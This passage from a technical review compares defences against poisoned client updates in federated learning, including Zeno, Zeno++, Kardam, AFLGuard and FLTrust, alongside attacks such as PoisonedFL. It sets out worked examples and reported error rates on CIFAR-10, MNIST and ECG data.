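The main CIFAR-10 experiment trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 200 rounds, with 10 clients holding 5,000 images each and a server holding 500. The attacks included flipped labels, reversed signs, random gradients, "A Little Is Enough", and inner product manipulation, in which every attacker sends the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.5. The table gives the share of malicious clients in each attack and the accuracy on test images. Random guessing achieves an accuracy of 0.10.

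| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 50% | Reversed signs, 60% | Random gradients, 50% | Inner product manipulation, 70% | A Little Is Enough, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Zeno (b = 3) | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| FLTrust | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| BANT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
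| AutoBANT | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| SimBANT | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

BANT and its variants kept most of their accuracy under every attack. BANT itself gave up about four points when nobody attacked.

The comparison was unfair to Zeno, though, because Molodtsov and colleagues set b = 3 while 4 to 7 of the 10 clients were malicious, so Zeno's condition b ≥ q never held. FLTrust may also have suffered from its settings, since it was 13 points behind plain averaging even without an attack. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's collapse to a need for an honest majority, but it doesn't require one.

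Their second experiment is a fairer test of Zeno. Five clients, each representing a hospital with 10,000 to 20,000 electrocardiograms, trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The server used only 100 recordings, from a public dataset unconnected with the hospitals. The measure is the G-mean, the square root of the product of the share of sick patients the model detects and the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. A model that gives everyone the same diagnosis scores zero.

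| Method | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 | Random gradients, 3 of 5 | Inner product manipulation, 4 of 5 | A Little Is Enough, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Zeno (b = 2) | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Zeno (b = 3) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Zeno (b = 4) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BANT | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
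| AutoBANT | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| SimBANT | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With b = 3, Zeno was an excellent detector and matched BANT in every column, but with b = 2 it was useless. BANT therefore has a large advantage in not needing b.

The condition b ≥ q does not explain the whole table. Zeno failed with b = 2 and two attackers using "A Little Is Enough", even though the condition held. It worked with b = 3 and four attackers using inner product manipulation, where the condition did not hold. In the second case, the only honest client sends g and each attacker sends −0.5g. If the server keeps the honest update and one malicious update, their average is 0.25g, which still points in the right direction. With b = 2, the server keeps a second malicious update, and the three updates sum to zero. If the attackers had multiplied by −1 instead of −0.5, they would have cancelled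 the honest update with b = 3 as well.

The variants also differ in ways that the G-mean doesn't show. When labels were flipped, AutoBANT detected 96 per cent of patients with atrial fibrillation but wrongly flagged 35 per cent of people without it. BANT was steadier, but not on every diagnosis. It detected about 82 per cent of cases of first-degree AV block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, when no clients were malicious, but 67 per cent when three of the five clients reversed the signs of their updates.

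Molodtsov and colleagues ran two harder tests on CIFAR-10. In the first, 40 of 100 clients used the "A Little Is Enough" attack. All three variants still learned, but more slowly, and BANT's accuracy dipped from time to time during the 800 rounds. In the second, they divided the images unevenly among 10 clients. When the division was very uneven, BANT's accuracy swung widely from round to round, while AutoBANT and SimBANT rose smoothly to between 85 and 88 per cent. A plausible reason is that honest clients with few classes again look harmful on the server's more balanced images, so BANT leaves their updates out for that round.

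## How can updates be judged one at a time, as they arrive?

Zeno and BANT compare all the updates in a round, so the server must wait for the slowest client. In *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 clients of unequal speed. When they made the spread of computing power twelve times as wide, training took twice as long.

Asynchronous training removes the wait. The server applies each update on arrival, x ← x − γg, and sends the new model straight back to that client. But by the time a client's update arrives, other clients' updates have usually changed the model. The update is then stale, meaning the client computed it for an older version of the model.

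Stale updates can do damage even without an attacker. In the earlier example, the model is at (3, 4), the loss is ½‖x‖² and the step size is 0.1. Suppose twenty honest clients download this model and each correctly sends back the gradient (3, 4). The first ten steps move the model to the minimum at (0, 0). The next ten move it to (−3, −4), where the loss is 12.5 again.

### Why an honest majority stops helping

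When a single update arrives, the server has no other updates to rank it against. It could collect several updates in a row and compare those, but Xie and colleagues point out that one malicious client may have sent them all.

The share of malicious clients also matters less, because fast clients send more updates than slow ones. If two of ten clients are malicious and work ten times as fast as the others, they send 20 of every 28 updates. The analysis in *Weight for Robustness* (2025) therefore assumes that fewer than half of the updates are malicious, instead of limiting the share of malicious clients.

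Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* that some limit of this kind is necessary. If delays can be arbitrarily long and the server may accept any number of gradients in a row from one client, a single malicious client can prevent learning by sending gradients so fast that the server receives no others. The proof assumes that the server will apply these gradients even when they are harmful, which a server with its own data need not do.

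Their own method, Kardam, has no root dataset and uses two filters.

- The Lipschitz filter relies on the loss being smooth: if the model has moved only a little, the gradient should have changed only a little. The server divides the distance between the new gradient and the last one it applied by the distance the model moved in that step. It compares this ratio with similar ratios from each client's own successive gradients, and rejects the new gradient if its ratio is unusually high.
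- The frequency filter stops a few clients from flooding the server. If f clients may be malicious, no group of f clients can supply more than f of any 2f + 1 gradients accepted in a row.

Kardam also gives stale gradients less weight. Its guarantee requires more than 3f + 1 clients, where f is the number of malicious clients, so it covers at most two of ten. The frequency filter relies on the identity of each gradient's sender, and Xie and colleagues object that a malicious client can fake its identity. In synchronous training the server can at least discard duplicate identities within a round, but asynchronous training has no rounds.

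### From Zeno+ to Zeno++

Xie and colleagues kept Zeno's descent score and replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold. In their first version, Zeno+, the server computes its own gradient v on a random batch from the root dataset. It rescales each arriving gradient to the length of v, computes the descent score, and applies the gradient if the score is at least −γε, where ε is a small constant. The server no longer has to guess how many clients are malicious, or know which ones.

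Zeno+ must recompute v for every new model and measure the loss again for every arriving gradient. Xie and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they considered it too slow. Zeno++ takes two shortcuts.

1. For a short step, the loss falls by about γ⟨v, g⟩, the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. The server uses this first-order approximation instead of measuring the loss.
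2. The server recomputes v only now and then, either when it is idle or after every k updates. Xie and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of clients.

The server therefore accepts a rescaled gradient g if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε.

This is a test of direction alone. Rescaling makes ‖g‖ equal to ‖v‖, so the inner product is ‖v‖² cos(v, g), where cos(v, g) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Dividing both sides by γ‖v‖² and rearranging gives

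cos(v, g) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖².

The constant ρ, which penalised long updates in Zeno, now only sets how closely a client must agree with the server. With the settings from the experiments (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1) and the exact gradient v = (3, 4), the threshold is 0.02 − 0.1/25 = 0.016, or an angle of about 89 degrees. The results for the five gradients from the Zeno example are as follows. The two scores must reach −0.01.

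| Gradient | After rescaling | Zeno+ score | Zeno++ score | Cosine with v | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 2.325 | 2.45 | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 1.825 | 1.95 | 0.8 | Yes |
| (4, −3) | (4, −3) | −0.175 | −0.05 | 0 | No |
| (−3, −4) | (−3, −4) | −2.675 | −2.55 | −1 | No |
| (300, 400) | (3, 4) | 2.325 | 2.45 | 1 | Yes |

Rescaling turns (300, 400), which Zeno ranked last, into a perfect update.

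Rescaling also limits the damage from staleness. If the server refreshed v after every step, the twenty stale gradients (3, 4) would move the model less and less as it approached the minimum, and the loss would end at about 0.2 instead of 12.5.

The approximation makes the test slightly too lenient. In every row of the table, the Zeno++ score is 0.125 higher than the Zeno+ score because the first-order formula ignores the curvature of the loss. A gradient at 89 degrees to v passes Zeno++ even though it raises the loss from 12.50 to 12.58. Zeno+ would reject it, since its cut-off here is about 86 degrees. A larger ρ would make Zeno++ stricter, but Xie and colleagues found that it also slowed training.

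The test becomes even more lenient as training converges. The server's gradient gets shorter, so ε/‖v‖² grows and the threshold falls. With these settings, the threshold is negative once ‖v‖ drops below about 2.2, and below about 0.31 even an exactly reversed gradient passes. The steps are short by then, and the formula never accepts an update predicted to raise the loss by more than γε, or 0.01. The accuracy of that prediction depends on v, which may be several updates old.

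### Zeno++ on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for the server and divided the rest at random among ten clients. The clients and the server all computed gradients on batches of 128 images. The server refreshed v after every ten updates, so its workload per update was a tenth of a client's. To simulate staleness, they delayed each client's gradient by a random number of updates, up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 15.

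Without an attack, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than undefended asynchronous training and faster than Kardam. In the main attack, malicious clients sent the true gradient multiplied by −10. With four malicious clients, Zeno++ was slightly slower than undefended training had been without an attack. With eight, it was slower still but made reasonable progress, while Kardam and undefended training failed.

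A model trained only on the server's 2,500 images did much worse than Zeno++, so the clients' gradients contributed something those images could not. When there were malicious clients, Kardam did worse than this server-only model, so a server using Kardam would have done better to ignore its clients.

The comparison puts Kardam at a disadvantage, because its guarantee does not cover four malicious clients out of ten, let alone eight. The attack is also easy for Zeno++ to detect. Multiplying a gradient by −10 lengthens it, which rescaling undoes, and reverses its direction, which a test of direction detects. A clever attacker would send a gradient closer to 89 degrees from the validation gradient, which would be harder to detect.

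### What it costs to reject half the honest gradients

Zeno++ stopped most of the malicious gradients, but it also rejected about half of the honest ones. Kardam rejected nearly 99 per cent of the honest gradients. With four malicious clients out of ten, the accepted gradients from the six honest clients amounted to about three clients' work under Zeno++ and less than a tenth of one client's work under Kardam.

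Damaskinos and colleagues had expected far less waste. In their analysis, the Lipschitz filter causes a loss of at most a quarter when two of ten clients are malicious. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to long runs of malicious gradients, which Kardam's analysis excludes. But *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in a separate test, with Kardam filtering out honest gradients at about the same rate as malicious ones.

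Sampling noise may be another cause. The Lipschitz filter compares gradients from two different clients after the model has moved by a single step. If one honest client sends (3, 4) and the next sends (0, 5), the gradients are 3.2 apart while the model has moved only 0.5, a ratio of 6.3. Exact gradients of this loss would always give a ratio of 1.

Noise can also explain the rejections under Zeno++. Two honest gradients computed on different batches share only the part that reflects the data as a whole. If that part makes up 1 per cent of each gradient's squared length, the cosine between them is about 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.016. This threshold is quite strict in a large network, although nearly half of all directions pass it in two dimensions. With a million parameters, the cosine between v and a random vector is typically about 0.001.

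Without an attack, Zeno++ was only slightly slower than training that used every gradient, despite the number of gradients it rejected. The rejected gradients were the ones that agreed least with the server's, so many of them were probably mostly noise. The images were also divided at random among clients, so other clients could supply whatever information a rejected gradient contained. If clients' data differ, the server may repeatedly reject the same unusual clients, and the model would then never learn from their data.

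### AFLGuard: testing distance instead of angle

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, argue that a positive cosine is the wrong test, because staleness and differences in data can make an honest update point away from the server's. Their server accepts an update g if it is close enough to the server's own update gₛ:

‖g − gₛ‖ ≤ λ‖gₛ‖.

The server applies the update without rescaling it, so the test has to catch updates that are too long as well as those that point in the wrong direction. Suppose gₛ = (3, 4) and λ = 1.5, one of the two values that Fang and colleagues used. The limit is 7.5. The distances of the five gradients from gₛ are 0, 3.2, 7.1, 10 and 495, so the first three pass, including the one at right angles to gₛ.

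A λ above 1 lets some reversed gradients pass. The reversed gradient at half length, (−1.5, −2), is exactly 7.5 away from gₛ, so it is accepted too. Each such update undoes half of an honest step, so the attack would reverse the direction of training only if malicious updates outnumbered honest ones by more than two to one. Fang and colleagues tested AFLGuard with up to 45 per cent malicious clients, and on MNIST its error stayed close to that of undefended training without an attack.

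AFLGuard also tolerated much older server updates than Zeno++ did. On MNIST, it remained robust when the server refreshed its update only once every 200 iterations, while Zeno++ withstood an adaptive attack only up to a delay of 80. However, Fang and colleagues chose λ using 200 clean examples with the same distribution as the clients' data, which a server would need in addition to its 100 root examples.

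### What a 2026 test found

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested both methods against ten attacks in *SecureAFL*. The table compares the two papers' error rates on CIFAR-10. Both papers used the same type of network, 100 root images, a maximum client delay of 10 and 20 per cent malicious clients.

| Attack | Undefended, 2022 | Zeno++, 2022 | AFLGuard, 2022 | Undefended, 2026 | Zeno++, 2026 | AFLGuard, 2026 |
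|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Flipped labels | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Random noise | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

AFLGuard's results barely changed, but Zeno++ went from much worse than AFLGuard to slightly better. The most likely reason is the difference in root images. In 2022, half of them came from a single class, while Gao and colleagues drew theirs evenly from the clients' own data. The training settings also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

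Zeno++ did badly elsewhere in the 2026 tests. On CIFAR-100, an adaptive attack raised its error from 0.48 to 0.83. On a regression task with driving data from ten clients, its error grew without limit under three of the four attacks, including reversed signs. AFLGuard's error stayed finite, but reversed signs raised it from 0.18 to 0.43. On CIFAR-10, Sageflow, another method that uses server data, had a higher error than no defence under flipped labels, reversed signs and random noise.

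### Newer methods do without server data

Recent asynchronous defences mostly try to avoid using a root dataset. Gao and colleagues, Cox and colleagues and *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) raise the familiar objections about privacy and the difficulty of obtaining suitable data. Without a root dataset, the server needs something else to compare an update with.

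Cox and colleagues' method, Catalyst, goes back to waiting, but only for some of the clients. If f clients may be malicious, the server waits for 2f + 1 updates to the current model and keeps the largest cluster of similar ones. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, it waits for 41 updates. If a late update fits the cluster, the server uses it in the next step. Catalyst beat Kardam in Cox and colleagues' tests, but they did not compare it with Zeno++.

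SecureAFL estimates the updates that haven't arrived. The server first rejects an update if it has changed too abruptly since the same client's previous one. It then uses every other client's past updates, and how the model has changed since, to predict what that client would send now, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the real update and the predictions. The predictions were rough on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the average error was 81 per cent of the true update's length early in training and 59 per cent towards the end. Even so, the method's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.23 without an attack, 0.29 with flipped labels and 0.30 with random noise, slightly lower than Zeno++'s under both attacks.

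Like Kardam, SecureAFL requires the server to identify who sent each update, because it needs a history for each client. Its guarantee requires an honest majority, and Gao and colleagues tested the method with at most 40 per cent malicious clients. Zeno++ still learned when 80 per cent were malicious.

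## How does FLTrust weigh updates by their direction?

Zeno++ uses the angle between a client's update and the server's own as a pass-or-fail test. FLTrust (Cao et al., NDSS 2021) uses the same angle to weight each update. Like Zeno, it works in rounds, so the server receives every update before combining them, but unlike Zeno, it doesn't need an estimate of the number of malicious clients.

### One round of FLTrust

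The server acts as an extra client that it knows to be honest. Each round has five steps.

1. Each client starts from the current model w, trains on its own data and sends back its update, gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
2. The server runs the same training procedure on its root dataset of about 100 examples, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. The resulting change to the model is the reference update, g₀.
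3. The server computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the reference, cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖). The client's trust score is this cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
4. The server rescales every client's update to the length of the reference update.
5. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score, and moves the model by α times the result.

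In one formula, the combined update is

g = [ Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0) · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ ] / Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0).

The reference update sets the weights and the length, but it is not part of the average.

The five gradients from the Zeno example show the effect, with the exact gradient (3, 4) as the reference. (FLTrust's updates point downhill and gradients point uphill. When each client takes a single training step, the two differ only by a constant factor, so the cosines are the same.)

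| Gradient | Cosine with (3, 4) | Trust score | After rescaling | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) | 36% |
| (0, 5) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0, 5) | 29% |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| (300, 400) | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) | 36% |

Dividing the weighted sum, (6, 12), by the total of the trust scores, 2.8, gives a combined update of about (2.14, 4.29). With a step size of 0.1, this update reduces the loss from 12.5 to 10.26.

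Zeno with b = 2 combined the gradients into (2.33, 2) and reached a loss of 11.05. Zeno tests the whole step, including its length, so it drops (300, 400) for being too long and keeps the harmless (4, −3). FLTrust ignores length and gives (300, 400) full weight and (4, −3) zero weight. Both combined updates are within 13 degrees of the true gradient, and most of the difference in loss comes from their lengths, 4.8 for FLTrust and 3.1 for Zeno. Zeno's is shorter because (4, −3), at full weight, partly cancels the others.

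### What each step contributes

Cao and colleagues removed the steps one at a time and retrained the model on MNIST, with the uneven split described earlier and 20 malicious clients out of 100. The table gives the error rates. The last column is for an attack, described below, that was adapted to FLTrust.

| Version | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for trimmed mean | Adapted attack |
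|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's 100 examples only, no clients | 0.21 | – | – | – | – |
| Negative cosines not set to zero | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Rescaling only for updates longer than the reference | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Server's own update added to the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

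Setting negative cosines to zero matters most. Without it, the model was worse than one trained on the server's 100 examples, even when nobody attacked. A negative weight can turn a reversed gradient back around, as in ByGARS, but it also reduces the total weight that FLTrust divides by. In the example, keeping the −1 for (−3, −4) gives weights that add up to 1.8 and a combined update of (5, 8.9), twice as long as the reference. If a second client sends (−3, −4), the total falls to 0.8 and the combined update grows to (15, 25). A third brings the total to −0.2 and the combined update to (−75, −120), which is 28 times too long and in the wrong direction. Something similar can happen without an attack when client data are uneven, because some honest updates then have negative cosines and the total may come close to zero.

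Rescaling limits the damage that any client can do by sending a very long update. The combined update is an average of vectors that all have the reference's length, so it can never be longer than the reference. The reference also gives the server a length to rescale to, which a server without its own data has no obvious way to choose. Rescaling made little difference against the attacks in the table because they do not rely on length. The scaled backdoor does, and without rescaling it raised the error rate on ordinary images to 0.94, compared with 0.05 for the full method.

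Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to be honest, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious ones. Their evidence that lengthening helps is weak, because a version that only shortened long updates had an error rate of 0.06 in every test, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for the full method.

FLTrust leaves the server's own update out of the average, even though it is the one update the server can trust completely. Its trust score would be 1, and honest clients usually score much lower, so it would count for far more than any one of them despite being computed from only 100 examples. Including it raised the error rate slightly in most tests and to 0.94 under the adapted attack. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the small root dataset and the reduced influence of honest clients. That explains the small increases better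 than the large one, because 0.94 is far worse than the 0.21 that the server could reach without any clients.

### Trust is relative

The server divides by the sum of the trust scores, so only their ratios matter. Honest clients get equal weights whether their cosines are all 0.05 or all 1. This helps in large networks, where the cosines between honest updates are small. Zeno++ would reject an honest gradient just below its threshold, but FLTrust gives it a small weight as long as its cosine is positive.

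The drawback is that the server's step does not shrink when all the scores are low. If one client scores 0.01 and the others score zero, the server takes a full-length step in that one client's direction. If all of them score zero, the formula divides zero by zero. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of attacks on federated fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), avoids this by using the server's own update in such rounds.

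The same study recorded the trust scores of ten clients over 50 rounds, with a root dataset of 1,000 images. Honest clients scored 0.38 to 0.43 on average and malicious clients 0.16 to 0.29. Every client had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. With scores in these ranges, if half the clients were malicious, they would still have about 27 to 43 per cent of the weight. FLTrust therefore often reduces the weight of malicious updates without removing them, and gives zero weight only to updates that point away from the server's own update.

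### Results on six datasets

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets:

- MNIST, once with IID data and once with the uneven split.
- Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, both with the uneven split.
- CH-MNIST, 5,000 microscope images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, divided unevenly among 40 clients.
- Human Activity Recognition (HAR), sensor readings from the smartphones of 30 people, with each person as a client. The model has to tell whether the person is walking, climbing stairs, sitting and so on.

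The image datasets other than CH-MNIST had 100 clients. In every test, 20 per cent of the clients were malicious, and every client took one training step in each round. The server's 100 root examples were drawn at random from the clients' combined data, so they were as representative as a sample of that size can be. The server gave Krum and the trimmed mean the true number of malicious clients, which FLTrust did not need.

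The four untargeted attacks were label flipping, the attacks designed for Krum and for the trimmed mean, and the adapted attack. The attacker knew every honest client's update. The table gives each method's error rate without an attack and under whichever of the four damaged it most.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | Median, worst attack | Krum, worst attack |
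|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, uneven | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Under attack, FLTrust's error rate was never more than 0.04 above that of FedAvg without an attack. On the uneven MNIST data, the attack adapted to FLTrust gave the median an error rate of 0.90, compared with 0.43 under the attack designed for the median. FLTrust also held the success rate of the scaled backdoor to 0.03 or less, although stealthier backdoors are harder to stop. On the uneven MNIST data, FLTrust resisted the attacks equally well with 50 clients and with 400.

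FLTrust's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be too high. *FoggyTrust* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, could not reproduce it.

### An attack adapted to FLTrust

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attack designed specifically to defeat it, which had not been done for LFR or Zeno. They used the general method of the attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean. The attacker knows the honest updates, the reference update and FLTrust's formula. As in those attacks, it tries to move each parameter in the wrong direction, and it searches for the malicious updates that produce the largest total shift in the combined update.

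FLTrust ignores the length of updates, so the attacker only has to search over directions. It starts each malicious client's update from the attack designed for the trimmed mean, then tests a small random change. It moves the update along that change if the change increases the damage to the combined update, or the opposite way if it reduces the damage. After ten such moves the attacker goes on to the next malicious client, and it makes ten passes through all of them in each round of training.

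On all six datasets, FLTrust's error rates under this attack matched those under the attack designed for the trimmed mean to two decimal places. That could mean that attacks can do little damage to FLTrust, or that the search barely improved on its starting point. The second explanation is quite plausible, because each malicious client got 100 random trials per round and the MNIST network has more than 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

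FLTrust gives a malicious update at an angle θ to the reference a weight of cos θ. The update's contribution along the reference is proportional to cos²θ, which is never negative, so no client can pull the combined update backwards in that direction. Its sideways contribution is proportional to cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a better attacker could aim for that angle. An update at 80 degrees would point almost entirely sideways but would have a weight of only 0.17.

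Pushing sideways does limited harm when the reference matches the true gradient, but the server computes the reference from a batch of 32 or 64 examples, so the two can differ widely. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 4) but the server's batch gives (5, 0), which is 53 degrees away. A malicious client that knows the reference can send (3, −4). Its cosine with (5, 0) is 0.6, the same as that of the honest (3, 4), so both updates get the same trust score. Taken alone, the malicious step would raise the loss from 12.5 to 13.3. An attacker without access to the reference would have to guess the errors in the server's batch gradient that round.

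### How many malicious clients can it tolerate?

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because a group's weight depends on the sum of its clients' trust scores. For example, if 40 honest clients score 0.4 each and 60 malicious clients score 0.1 each, the totals are 16 and 6. The malicious clients then get only 27 per cent of the weight, despite being 60 per cent of the clients.

On the uneven MNIST data, FLTrust withstood the attacks designed for other rules with up to 90 per cent malicious clients, and its error rate stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack. Krum's error rate reached 0.90 with 10 per cent malicious clients, and the error rates of the median and the trimmed mean passed 0.85 at 40 per cent.

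Under the adapted attack, which is the stricter test, FLTrust performed close to unattacked FedAvg with up to 60 per cent malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with somewhat more on the IID version of MNIST. The limit was 40 per cent on HAR and a little above that on CH-MNIST and the uneven MNIST data. These limits were measured for particular attacks. Cao and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any number of malicious clients, but only under conditions that neural networks do not meet.

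### How many root examples does it need?

Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on the uneven MNIST data. With 100 examples, FLTrust's error rate under attack was similar to FedAvg's without an attack, and the scaled backdoor almost never succeeded. Using more examples improved both results only slightly. The server therefore needed about a sixth as many images as the average client, which held 600.

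A small root dataset is enough partly because the clients' updates correct the reference. In the example with the poor reference (5, 0), the trust scores of the five gradients are 0.6, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and the combined update is (3.4, 1.2). The reference is 53 degrees from the true gradient, and the combined update is 34 degrees from it. The reference only has to be accurate enough to distinguish broadly helpful directions from harmful ones, because the honest clients have far more data between them and their updates supply the detail. The server also draws a new batch from the root dataset in each round, so errors from unrepresentative batches do not always shift the update in the same direction.

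A skewed root dataset, such as one containing mostly one class, biases the reference update the same way every round, and adding more examples with the same skew doesn't help.

### Newer attacks and variants

Fang and Gong, two of FLTrust's designers, later developed a stronger untargeted attack, PoisonedFL, with a third colleague. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024, published at CVPR 2025) describes the attack. The attacker enrols fake clients without knowing the server's defence or the honest clients' data or updates.

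Attacks before PoisonedFL work out a new direction in each round, so their effects partly cancel. For example, 100 pushes of length 1 in random directions move a model by about 10 in total, while 100 pushes in the same direction move it by 100. In PoisonedFL, the attacker therefore chooses once, at random, whether to push each parameter up or down, and then adjusts only the sizes of the pushes in each round.

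1. It looks at how the global model changed in the previous round and subtracts an estimate of its own contribution. What remains indicates how large the honest changes to each parameter typically are, and the fake updates copy those proportions.
2. It sets the overall length of the fake updates in proportion to the length of the last global change.
3. It checks whether the global model has been moving in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds more often than chance would explain. If it hasn't, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, and the attacker makes them shorter.

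The table gives FLTrust's error rates in tests with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, where a tenth of the clients took part in each round. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 types of customer. In several of the seven older attacks, the attacker could see every honest client's update.

| Dataset | No attack | Worst of seven older attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
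| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Purchase | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

An error rate of 0.90 is equivalent to random guessing on the three image datasets, so PoisonedFL left FLTrust's models almost useless. Rescaling and low trust scores weaken the attack in any one round, but the remaining effect accumulates over many rounds. On Purchase, three older attacks raised the error rate to between 0.56 and 0.65, whereas it never exceeded 0.20 in the original tests with 20 per cent malicious clients and a representative root dataset. On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL broke FLTrust with only 5 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones.

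Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *XFED*. They ran seven attacks, including PoisonedFL, against FLTrust in eight combinations of dataset and network, compared it with nine other aggregation methods, and called it the most consistent and effective defence. No attack reduced its accuracy by more than about 12 percentage points, and PoisonedFL reduced it by at most 7. In their own attack, each malicious client works alone and uses past global models to estimate how far it can stray undetected. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy by 9 points with FLTrust, 22 with Multi-Krum and 51 with the trimmed mean. However, none of these attacks was adapted to FLTrust.

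The two papers disagree about the same attack on the same defence, and the most obvious differences between their set-ups don't explain it. Mouri and colleagues used mostly IID datasets and usually had every client take part in every round, but the PoisonedFL paper found that neither the unevenness of the data nor the share of clients taking part made much difference to the attack. The length of training might matter, because PoisonedFL relies on accumulation across rounds and Mouri and colleagues trained for only about 250 rounds on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. FLTrust's resistance to persistent attacks is therefore uncertain. Fake clients are also far easier to enrol in a system open to any phone than in a consortium of hospitals that have checked each other's identity.

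*StratFL* (2026) tested FLTrust and other methods against attackers who poison the model covertly. On MNIST, all the methods kept about 99 per cent accuracy with up to 40 per cent malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust lost accuracy earlier than the paper's new method as the malicious share rose to 50 per cent.

*FoggyTrust* divides 100 clients into groups of ten and computes trust scores within each group instead of across all clients. On wildlife photographs, the attack designed for the trimmed mean reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 0.638 to 0.430, but FoggyTrust's only from 0.646 to 0.603. FoggyTrust did worse than FLTrust against flipped labels on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Updates from clients with flipped labels look plausible and agree with one another, and in a group of ten, a few malicious clients with overly high trust scores can outweigh the honest ones.

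## What do the mathematical guarantees promise?

Experiments with a handful of attacks cannot rule out a better one, as PoisonedFL showed for FLTrust. A proof covers anything a malicious client might send, as long as its assumptions hold. The general results on learning from mostly bad data are sound, and they explain why a few trusted examples are so valuable. The convergence theorems for particular defences are much weaker than they look. Zeno's theorem is false as stated, and FLTrust's bound grows with every round.

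### Why clients alone cannot break a tie

Suppose 100 clients hold images of handwritten digits. Fifty label them correctly. The other fifty are malicious and relabel every digit l as 9 − l, so that a 3 becomes a 6, but otherwise train correctly. In every round, the server receives two equal groups of updates, each internally consistent. If the second labelling were the correct one and the first group were malicious, the server would receive exactly the same updates. Any rule that uses only the updates must therefore produce the same model in both cases, and that model is wrong in at least one of them.

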